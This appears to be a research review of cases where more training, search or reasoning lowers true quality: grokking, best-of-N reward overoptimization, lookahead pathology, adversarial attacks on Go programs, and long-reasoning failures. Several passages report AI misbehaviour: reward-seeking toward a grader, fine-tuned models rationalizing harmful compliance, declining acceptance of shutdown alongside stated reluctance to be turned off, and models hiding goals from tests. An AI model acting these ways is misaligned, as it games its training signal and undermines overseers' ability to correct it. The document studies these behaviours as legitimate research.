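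Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on weight decay, but grokking also happens without it, as in the million-step example. They accept that their theory is therefore incomplete and suggest that ordinary training may have a weaker effect of the same kind. Researchers also dispute whether smaller weights lead to the general solution or the general solution allows the weights to shrink. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, find some truth in both views. They could trigger grokking at any point in training by making each update larger relative to the size of the weights.

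### Maps of outcomes and the length of the delay

In 2026, Bi and colleagues mapped when grokking happens for addition modulo 113 by varying the share of sums used for training and the strength of weight decay. For most combinations, the most common outcome was that the network failed to memorize the training sums, memorized them without generalizing, or grokked. Grokking occupied a band in the middle of the map, and the edge of the band shifted with weight decay. In separate experiments with weight decay fixed, they varied the modulus and placed the boundary at about 39–42% of the sums. The transition became sharper with larger moduli, which they take as evidence of a true threshold.

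That boundary is not a general minimum. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized with 30% of the sums modulo 113, and Varma and colleagues' slowest example did so with 12%. The networks and training settings differed. Bi and colleagues also stopped training after 40,000 steps, so "memorizes without generalizing" on their map means that the network had not generalized by then.

Training can fail when weight decay is too high as well as when it is too low. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates that, for its networks and training length, grokking starts at a weight decay of 0.0158 (95% confidence interval 0.0109 to 0.0200) and learning collapses at much higher values. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* sorted 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 by weight decay and by learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Besides grokking, memorization and failure to learn,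 it found runs that fitted the training data and later lost that fit. Testing those runs before they lost it would have given too favorable a picture.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a formula for the length of the delay. Weight decay multiplies the weights by the same factor, slightly below 1, at every step, so they shrink exponentially. The time they take to shrink from the size typical of memorization to the size typical of the general solution therefore depends on the logarithm of the ratio:

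delay ∝ log(V_mem / V_post) / (ηλ)

Here V_mem and V_post are the sums of squared weights at memorization and after grokking, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. In the experiments, V_mem was between 7.5 and 28.5 times V_post. With ηλ = 0.001, the formula gives a delay of about 2,000 to 3,400 steps, multiplied by a constant that the theory does not specify.

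Across 293 runs, the predicted effect of weight decay on the delay explained 97% of the variation, and that of learning rate explained 92%. Forecasts made at the moment of memorization, using a version of the formula, were off by 34.6% on average. That is accurate enough to help plan a training run, but not to predict exactly when the change will happen. The formula also applies only within a range of weight decay. Its predicted delay becomes infinite as weight decay approaches zero, but networks have grokked without any weight decay.

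Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, show how this can happen in a model simple enough to analyze exactly. Each example contains one weak feature that always indicates the correct label and hundreds of uninformative random features. The model quickly fits the training labels using chance patterns in the random features. It learns to use the weak feature more slowly, over a time inversely proportional to that feature's strength, so the delay occurs even without weight decay. Strong weight decay can even prevent the model from generalizing well. With a feature strength of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the model never reached 95% test accuracy.

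Test accuracy also improves late when there are nearly as many random features as training examples. The model then relies on the random features for a long time, and test accuracy stays low even after the model has learned the useful feature. Similar curves can therefore have different causes, and a forecast based on shrinking weights may fail when the delay comes from a weak signal.

### How common grokking is

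*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that grokking has little direct relevance to practical AI. It occurs mostly on small, artificial datasets and usually becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. In large-scale training, performance on new data generally improves along with performance on the training data.

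Reports of grokking elsewhere don't fully answer this objection. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules. According to Jeffares and van der Schaar, however, this required starting the network with greatly inflated weights, and studies of such data without that step find no grokking. Liu and colleagues could also remove grokking from the arithmetic tasks, so the delay is avoidable even there. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking in other kinds of model, including linear regression, and could induce it by adding irrelevant information to the data. This shows that grokking does not require a neural network, but not that it is common in practice.

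Varma and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect large models to change more smoothly, rather than go suddenly from failure to perfection. Modular addition has one inefficient solution that a model learns quickly and one efficient solution that it learns slowly, with nothing in between. Language draws on many skills, from spelling to arithmetic, and the circuits for them probably develop at many different speeds. But a flat test score does not guarantee that a model's other properties have settled. Jeffares and van der Schaar also cite work in which robustness to attack, or performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, kept improving after ordinary test scores had leveled off.

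### Late changes in large models

Recent research on large models has found changes late in training other than grokking, in which a model fits its training data almost perfectly and then, after a long plateau, generalizes. As with grokking, these changes mean that testing one checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) does not establish how a later checkpoint will behave.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, to train Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little in some other subjects and was worse at following instructions. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that this kind of training does not generalize.

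After eight passes, the model had improved in all of these areas. Its score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. Several scores dipped before recovering. But with 16 passes and a high learning rate that never decreased, scores later fell on most tests, including mathematics.

A claim about how training length affects a model needs to specify the number of passes through the data as well as the number of steps. Ren and colleagues compared two runs of 640 steps each, one with eight passes through 2,500 examples and one with a single pass through 20,000. The run with repeated examples did better on the science questions, 59.9% against 46.8%.

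Recovery also depended on the model. Stronger models improved across many subjects, while weaker ones gained little or got worse, even at mathematics, and tended to write longer answers. The study included models as small as 1.7B parameters. An experiment could therefore miss the recovery by using only small models, however long it ran, or by stopping too early with large ones.

After the training, the models reasoned better but complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after writing in their reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Safety declined much more when the training data included written reasoning. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its reasoning scores alone would have missed this loss of safety.

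In reinforcement learning, a model may also learn to aim for its grader's approval instead of the intended goal. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims when the grader rewards what users want, because both then lead to the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking at several points in one training run of OpenAI's o3.

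*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates a model's aim of pleasing its grader from its aim of pleasing users or developers by changing what the model believes each of them wants. Teaching the model only that its grader likes a certain style of code isn't enough, because a model that adopts the style may be trying to please the grader or may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then measured whose preference the model followed.

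Later checkpoints sided more with the grader. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the result does not show what would happen in a complete training process. In this run, though, testing an early checkpoint would have underestimated reward-seeking in later ones.

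## Search and selection: when more optimization reduces true quality

Even after a model's training has finished, searching harder for good answers can make its answers worse. In best-of-N sampling, which selects the answer with the highest proxy reward from N samples, the selected answer's expected proxy reward keeps rising with N, but its true reward may rise and then fall. Researchers call this reward overoptimization or reward hacking, and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

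### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring overoptimization carefully takes a very large number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6B reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the 6B model's preferences between pairs of answers, then used each proxy to pick the highest-scoring of N answers from a 1.2B language model. As N increased, the true reward of the chosen answers rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning against the proxies produced a similar curve.

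To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the model's ordinary answers. For best-of-N it depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets the early gain and β the later loss. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline is slow. If the peak were at N = 150, the formula would put the return to the starting level at about N = 25 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well.

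Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their true reward fell less. More training data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the model generating the answers mattered less. A 6B model gained less from selection than the 1.2B model, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) examined the effect of training data more closely. They used a 70B model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, and N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward at any N. This peak rose linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit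 in ln M was almost as good, so the sharply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more selection cannot raise the limit, but more comparisons can. The limit shows where gains must stop, without implying that quality then falls.

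### What best-of-N does to quality

A short derivation shows when quality falls. Rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, so that an answer at rank 0.9 outscores 90% of the others. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u. A randomly sampled answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N independent answers ranks below u only if all N of them do, which has probability u^N. The derivative of u^N, which is N u^(N−1), is therefore the probability density of the winner's rank. Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true reward:

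V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Only the order of the scores matters. Rescaling the reward model's output changes nothing unless it changes the order.

Suppose Q is the chance that an answer is correct: 0.4 below the 90th percentile of proxy score, 0.8 from the 90th to the 99th, and 0.2 above the 99th. The proxy is useful over most of its range but gives its very highest scores to answers that are usually wrong. The integral becomes

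V(N) = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.99^N − 0.4 × 0.9^N

| Candidates (N) | Chance that the selected answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.20 |

Best-of-N performs best at N = 20, and from N = 94 onward it does worse than picking one answer at random. The problem barely affects average accuracy over all answers. If the highest-scoring 1% of answers were as good as those just below them, overall accuracy would rise only from 0.434 to 0.440, but best-of-N accuracy at N = 256 would rise from 0.25 to 0.80.

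### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that V(N) has at most one turning point. That leaves four cases:

| True reward as N grows | Name |
|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Monotonic improvement |
| Rises, then falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls, then rises | Reward grokking |
| Keeps falling | Immediate decline |

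The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the top 0.01% of answers in the example above were correct 90% of the time, with everything else the same, V would be 0.64 at N = 16, 0.26 at N = 256 and 0.90 at N = 100,000, so it would change direction twice.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct condition, which is that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If true quality Q only rises with proxy rank, increasing N never lowers V. If Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak, which may be at N = 1. The four cases therefore cover every Q with at most one turning point.

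Adding a candidate to N earlier ones changes the result only if it outscores them all. It moves the winning rank past a level u with probability u^N(1 − u), because the N earlier candidates must all rank below u and the new one above it. This probability is greatest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of a tenth candidate depends mostly on how Q changes near the 90th percentile, and the effect of a hundredth depends mostly on how Q changes near the 99th.

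When Q has a single peak, a developer can stop increasing N once another candidate no longer helps, because no larger N will do better. Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to find the best N numerically, but their method needs true scores for a sample of answers. They also tested a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring answer, but not always the top one. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, a well-tuned version of this rule produced about 10% more true reward than standard best-of-N once N reached about 50.

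### The largest errors decide the outcome

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes. Gui and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the true reward is bounded and the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error. A very high score can come from a good answer or from a large error, and which is more likely depends on how much rarer errors become as they grow.

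Suppose half of all answers are correct, with true reward 1, and the rest are wrong, with true reward 0. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given proxy score is correct under three types of error, each with a scale of 1.

| Type of error | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (normal) | 82% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 75% | 60% | 51% |

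Large Gaussian errors are so rare that a wrong answer almost never gets an extreme score, so quality keeps improving as the number of sampled answers, N, grows. The improvement is slow because each further increase in the top score requires multiplying N by a larger factor. With Laplace errors, each additional unit of error reduces the likelihood by the same factor. A high score is therefore some evidence of quality, but an even higher score is no stronger evidence, so the true reward levels off above the average for randomly chosen answers. With heavy tails, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99. The highest scores are then almost no evidence of quality, and the true reward eventually returns to that average. If the true reward was above the average at some smaller N, it must have peaked and then fallen.

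This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that independent normal errors could not explain the decline they measured, since true reward would then keep rising with proxy reward. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops improving them.

A more accurate proxy can delay the decline without preventing it. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with very heavy-tailed errors, the best N rose from 12 to 32 as the correlation between proxy and true reward rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The drop in true reward from its peak to N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73. When the error tails were closer to those of a normal distribution, true reward was still rising at N = 512, though the theory implies it must eventually fall.

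Gaussian errors are safe only if they are equally large for good and bad answers. If the worst answers have the most variable scores, they will dominate the highest scores, and best-of-N can select worse answers than random choice would. In one simulation of this kind, true reward declined even though the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83%.

### Why a test cannot certify a larger N

A defect in the top fraction d of answers has little effect until the number of candidates, N, is near 1/d. The chance that at least one candidate falls in that fraction is 1 − (1 − d)^N, which is also the formula for the chance of a rare failure over repeated attempts. If two proxies have the same Q outside that fraction, their results can differ by at most this chance multiplied by the full range of the true reward.

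In the worked example, the difference between the faulty proxy and one without the fault is 0.6 × (1 − 0.99^N), which is 0.006 at N = 1, about 0.06 at N = 10 and 0.38 at N = 100. A defect in the top 0.01% of answers would be even harder to find, because a sample of 32 candidates has only a 0.3% chance of including an answer from that region.

Gui and colleagues use this to prove that a developer cannot use a finite pool of answers to certify an N larger than the pool. For any pool size and any margin of measurement error, another possible Q gives nearly the same results up to that size, but its true reward eventually returns to the average. Testing more prompts makes the measurements more precise but does not extend them beyond the pool size. A developer who samples 256 answers per prompt and sees steady improvement has evidence only about N up to 256. Conclusions about larger N require larger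 pools or an assumption about the proxy's largest errors.

### How rare the failures were in real pools

Best-of-N often works well in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 trained reward models on five public tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. They used 32 answers per prompt from each of four models released in 2024. The four highest-scoring answers were correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

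Of the six, only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in correctness, which peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by N = 32. Three others clearly reduced correctness from the second candidate onward, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. The high-scoring wrong programs looked polished, being about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to include a description of the function.

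These six reward models were poor judges of code in general. Their ranking accuracy on the programming task was between 39% and 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also about as good as a measure based only on the top answers at predicting where limiting N would help. These failures therefore did not come from the hidden defect that the theory allows in a proxy that otherwise ranks well. Results also depended on which model wrote the code. Eurus-RM-7B's top choices were better than average among programs by Llama 3 8B but worse than average among those by Claude 3 Haiku.

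There were two partial exceptions outside programming. Limiting N also helped on one half of the data for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, one reward model was given MATH-500 answers without the questions, and its selections got worse after N = 4. Correctness had dropped by 6 points at N = 256. The drop was no longer statistically clear when a placeholder replaced the question and the usual chat format was kept, so the missing question alone did not explain it. With the full question, none of the four reward models in that experiment showed a clear decline on either of two mathematics tests.

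These results are compatible with the regular declines that Gao and colleagues measured. They often used very small proxies and searched as far as N = 60,000, whereas most of the real pools stopped at N = 32. Overoptimization seems uncommon for small N with a competent reward model, but the real pools don't show what happens at N = 1,000.

### Looking further ahead

Search depth is the number of steps ahead that a program considers before judging the result. It differs from the number of samples in best-of-N, which compares complete answers and scores each one once. A game-playing program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, estimates how good the positions at the ends of the branches are, and passes those estimates back through the tree to choose its next move. Considering more moves at each point makes the tree wider, and following them further makes it deeper. Many programs have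 a single limit on the total number of positions they visit, and they divide that total between width and depth.

Searching deeper usually helps, but not always. In minimax search, the program assumes that each player will pick their best move. A position is lost for the player to move only if every available move loses. Suppose the program misjudges 10% of positions, independently of one another. One wrong estimate is enough to make a lost position look winnable, which will happen 19% of the time with two available moves and 65% of the time with ten. The next level of the tree can correct some of these mistakes, so whether searching deeper helps overall depends on the game.

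In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, recount. This is called lookahead pathology. A later analysis by Nau and colleagues identified three factors that make it worse:

- Many available moves at each position, which give errors more chances to matter.
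- Low similarity between neighboring positions. In most real games, a strong position tends to lead to other strong ones, so a mistaken estimate stands out against its neighbors.
- A coarse evaluation that can take only a few values and so cannot separate a slightly better position from a slightly worse one.

Nau and colleagues found that the problem was not widespread in real games, though it could occur in some parts of chess and some variants of the board game Kalah.

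Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether the same thing happens in Monte Carlo tree search, the method used by the Go program AlphaGo. This method explores promising-looking moves more and rates each move by the average result of the positions visited below it. The researchers generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side or the other, and varied the "critical rate", the chance that a move other than the designated correct one throws away a win. For each setting, they ran the search on 500 games, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions.

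At a critical rate of 1, where any wrong move loses, larger search budgets led to worse decisions regardless of the other settings. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored them more evenly. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that the failure can happen even when the program knows the true value of every position it visits, provided the search explores evenly enough. With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, about two-thirds of the deep positions where the first player is to move are wins for that player, whether the opening move was right or wrong. A small search can distinguish the two opening moves, but a larger one averages in so many deep positions that the difference fades.

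Earlier theory guarantees that this kind of search finds the best move if it runs long enough, so the decline must eventually end, but in the worst case that takes impractically long. The evidence for real games is also limited. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had an estimated critical rate above 0.9, but they did not test whether searching longer leads to worse moves in chess. They recommend that users plot decision quality against search budget for their application.

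### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Search can improve a program's play and still leave a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and KataGo did not learn during the attack.

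The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could not change the outcome. A new adversary trained against the patched version learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new adversary |
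|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific fault. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help.

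More search slightly reduced the patched version's losses, so these results do not show a reversal. The result at ten million positions comes from a different version, so the three rows do not form a single curve, although the two versions were about equally strong in ordinary play. Search probably helped so little because KataGo evaluates the positions in its search tree with the same network that misjudges the ring. It can avoid the trap only if it searches far enough ahead to reach a position that the network evaluates correctly.

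*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three stronger defenses: training on hand-made examples of the trap, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variations on that attack.

### When the best-scoring translation is empty

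In machine translation, a perfect search can give a useless result. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible output. Checking them all is usually impractical, so programs use beam search, which builds the translation one token at a time and keeps only a few of the most probable partial versions at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne devised an exact search that always finds the most probable output and ran it on a standard English–German test set.

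For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every token added. If a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the model gives a 2% chance to stopping immediately, the empty output is more probable than the good translation.

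Beam search hid the translation model's bias toward short outputs by failing to find the most probable output for most sentences, even when it kept 100 partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne confirmed this bias in the model's scores when they required a minimum length. The system had produced usable translations only because its search was imperfect, so improving the search without also correcting the scores would have made the translations worse.

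## Reasoning length: when longer thinking helps and when it harms

A model can also use extra computation on a single answer by writing out more reasoning before giving it. This generally improves results on hard problems. But according to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy rises with reasoning length only at first, and then models become unstable, repeat themselves and get less accurate. In experiments the paper reviews, models lengthened their reasoning mostly by revising what they had already written, and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

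*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against equating longer reasoning with sampling many complete answers or searching over partial ones, because these methods fail in different ways even when they use the same number of tokens. Most of the evidence in this section concerns a single chain of reasoning.

### Imposed and natural length

Gema and colleagues tested models both with an imposed reasoning length and with a length the models chose themselves. To impose a length, they told Claude and open-weight models to use a budget of, say, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and they used the low, medium and high settings of OpenAI's models. The models wrote more when asked for more, though not in proportion. To compare the lengths that models chose themselves, the researchers sampled five answers per question without mentioning a budget, ranked them by length and calculated the accuracy at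 each rank.

Comparing a model's short and long attempts at a question can give the opposite result from limiting its reasoning length, because a bad start may cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answers. Suppose that in 80% of attempts, a model starts with a good approach and answers correctly after 1,000 tokens. In the other 20%, it starts badly, reaches a contradiction and continues to 4,000 tokens, by which point it is right half the time. The short attempts are then 100% correct and the long ones 50%, so long reasoning looks harmful. But a limit of 1,000 tokens would lower overall accuracy from 90% to 80%, because every attempt that started badly would end in a wrong answer.

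Comparing answers to different questions adds another problem because harder questions lead to longer answers. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, gave five models tasks such as adding up a list of numbers. As the lists grew, correct answers got longer and the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially. Long answers would therefore be less accurate on average even if the extra length did no harm. Ranking the answers to each question separately removes the effect of difficulty, but a bad start can still make an answer both longer and less accurate.

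To learn whether to raise the reasoning setting, a developer needs an experiment that imposes different reasoning lengths. Natural variation in length is more useful for deciding which of a model's answers to distrust.

### Four ways longer reasoning goes wrong

Gema and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, all released in 2025, and found several ways in which longer reasoning can lower accuracy.

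The simplest is distraction, which caused Claude Opus 4's decline on the trivial counting questions. These contained up to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and models often started working with the numbers in them, considered the simple answer, then went back to the numbers. They seemed to be trying to use everything in the prompt, which works well on most questions. When the irrelevant material was Python code, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell further, to about 80%. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek R1 was right 70% of the time in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest, but its accuracy did not drop like this when the researchers imposed the length.

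Models also misapplied known solutions to questions that resembled famous problems. One question mentioned a 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models recognized the birthday paradox and began complicated calculations. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on such questions when the researchers set larger reasoning budgets. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant statements, possibly because these made the paradox harder to recognize.

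Longer reasoning can lead models to replace a sensible assumption with a worse one. In one task, models had to predict students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study predicted the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. With imposed reasoning budgets and no examples, longer reasoning clearly increased the errors of four of the nine models and reduced those of one. Giving the models eight or sixteen example students removed the problem for all but o3-mini.

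In logic puzzles, models lost track of the constraints. Each puzzle gave clues about people's properties and positions, and the model had to find the one arrangement that fitted them all. Even the largest puzzles could be solved directly in about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token limit. In their shortest solutions, models worked through the clues systematically, while in their longest they often tried every arrangement and second-guessed their deductions. All nine models were less accurate in their longer answers. But when the researchers set the reasoning length, four models improved with longer reasoning and the others showed no clear trend.

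| Task and model | Longer imposed reasoning | Naturally longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with mathematics, Claude Opus 4 | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Counting with mathematics, DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Less accurate |
| Counting with mathematics, QwQ-32B | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Counting with Python code, o3 | More accurate | No clear trend |
| Logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 | More accurate | Less accurate |

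Claude Opus 4's distraction on the counting task is the best evidence that extra reasoning can itself do harm, because it appeared with both methods. In the imposed version, the prompt insisted that the model use its whole budget, which may have forced it to keep writing after it had finished. But Claude models also became less accurate on this task as they reasoned longer when the prompt told them they could stop early.

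*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and something reliable can judge between them, and that length itself is not the source of improvement. A model that keeps returning to the same irrelevant number is not producing such attempts and has no reliable way to judge them.

These failures differ from those that come with model size. Longer reasoning caused little decline in performance on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, on which larger models had done worse, or on standard arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues designed most of their own tasks to provoke a decline, so their results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Newer models may fail on different questions or at different lengths.

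### Answers about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also reused 15 of Perez and colleagues' question sets, testing them only with imposed reasoning budgets. In the self-preservation set, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning got longer. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. If passing required acceptance in more than half of answers, Claude Sonnet 4 would pass with short reasoning and fail with long reasoning.

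Claude Sonnet 4's drop is too large to be sampling noise, since the set contains 953 questions. But the researchers focused on this set because its trends were clear, while most results on the other 14 sets were flat or noisy.

The content of the answers changed too. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny any preference about its own survival. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to be turned off but questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated. The instruction to use the whole budget may have encouraged it to elaborate on feelings it would otherwise have dismissed in a sentence. The result is good evidence that the same questionnaire can produce different results at different reasoning lengths, but it concerns only what the model writes about itself.

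### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Reasoning length may also affect whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned AI assume a superintelligent system would pursue its goals coherently, whereas humans, the most intelligent creatures known, are often "a hot mess" of inconsistent behavior. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a team that includes Sohl-Dickstein, turned this idea into a measurement. They asked each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

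error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The researchers divide total variance by total error for a set of questions. A value of 0 means the model's errors are perfectly consistent, and a value of 1 means they all come from inconsistency.

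Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer is four numbers, 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

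| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A four times, B six times | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The two middle rows have the same accuracy, but error-incoherence is higher when the wrong answers are spread out. Error-incoherence can also be high when the wrong answers don't vary. In the last row, the model's only wrong answer is B, but its error-incoherence is 0.9 because it usually answers correctly. If a model gives only one wrong answer to a question, this version of error-incoherence equals its accuracy. The main results on multiple-choice questions use a different measure of distance, but Hägele and colleagues report similar patterns with this one.

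The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models, on science and general-knowledge exams, software repairs and safety questions. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Because those questions were also harder, the researchers split the answers to each science question, and the attempts at each software repair, at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence but a similar average score.

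Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy on the science questions, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As with the logic puzzles, naturally long reasoning was associated with worse behavior, but asking for more reasoning did not cause it. The correlation between longer thinking and less consistent errors is therefore well supported, but the evidence does not show that raising the budget makes errors less consistent.

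The relationship with model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32B parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose slightly with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the error came from inconsistency.

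Developers can reduce variance by combining several answers. Averaging o4-mini's answers in groups reduced variance in inverse proportion to group size and left bias unchanged. This works for exam questions but is often impractical for an agent, whose first attempt may already have deleted a file or sent a message.

### The dispute over misaligned goals

From these results, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They argued that this makes research on badly chosen training goals relatively more important, because a model could still pursue such a goal consistently.

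In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that error-incoherence is a ratio and does not measure how dangerous a system is. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would count as highly incoherent even if it rarely made mistakes. A broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also distinguished a lack of ability from a tendency to pursue the wrong goal. The small networks in the imitation experiment had high bias because they were bad at the task, not because they had another aim. A system hiding its goals might behave well throughout the tests, so its measured errors would not reveal those goals.

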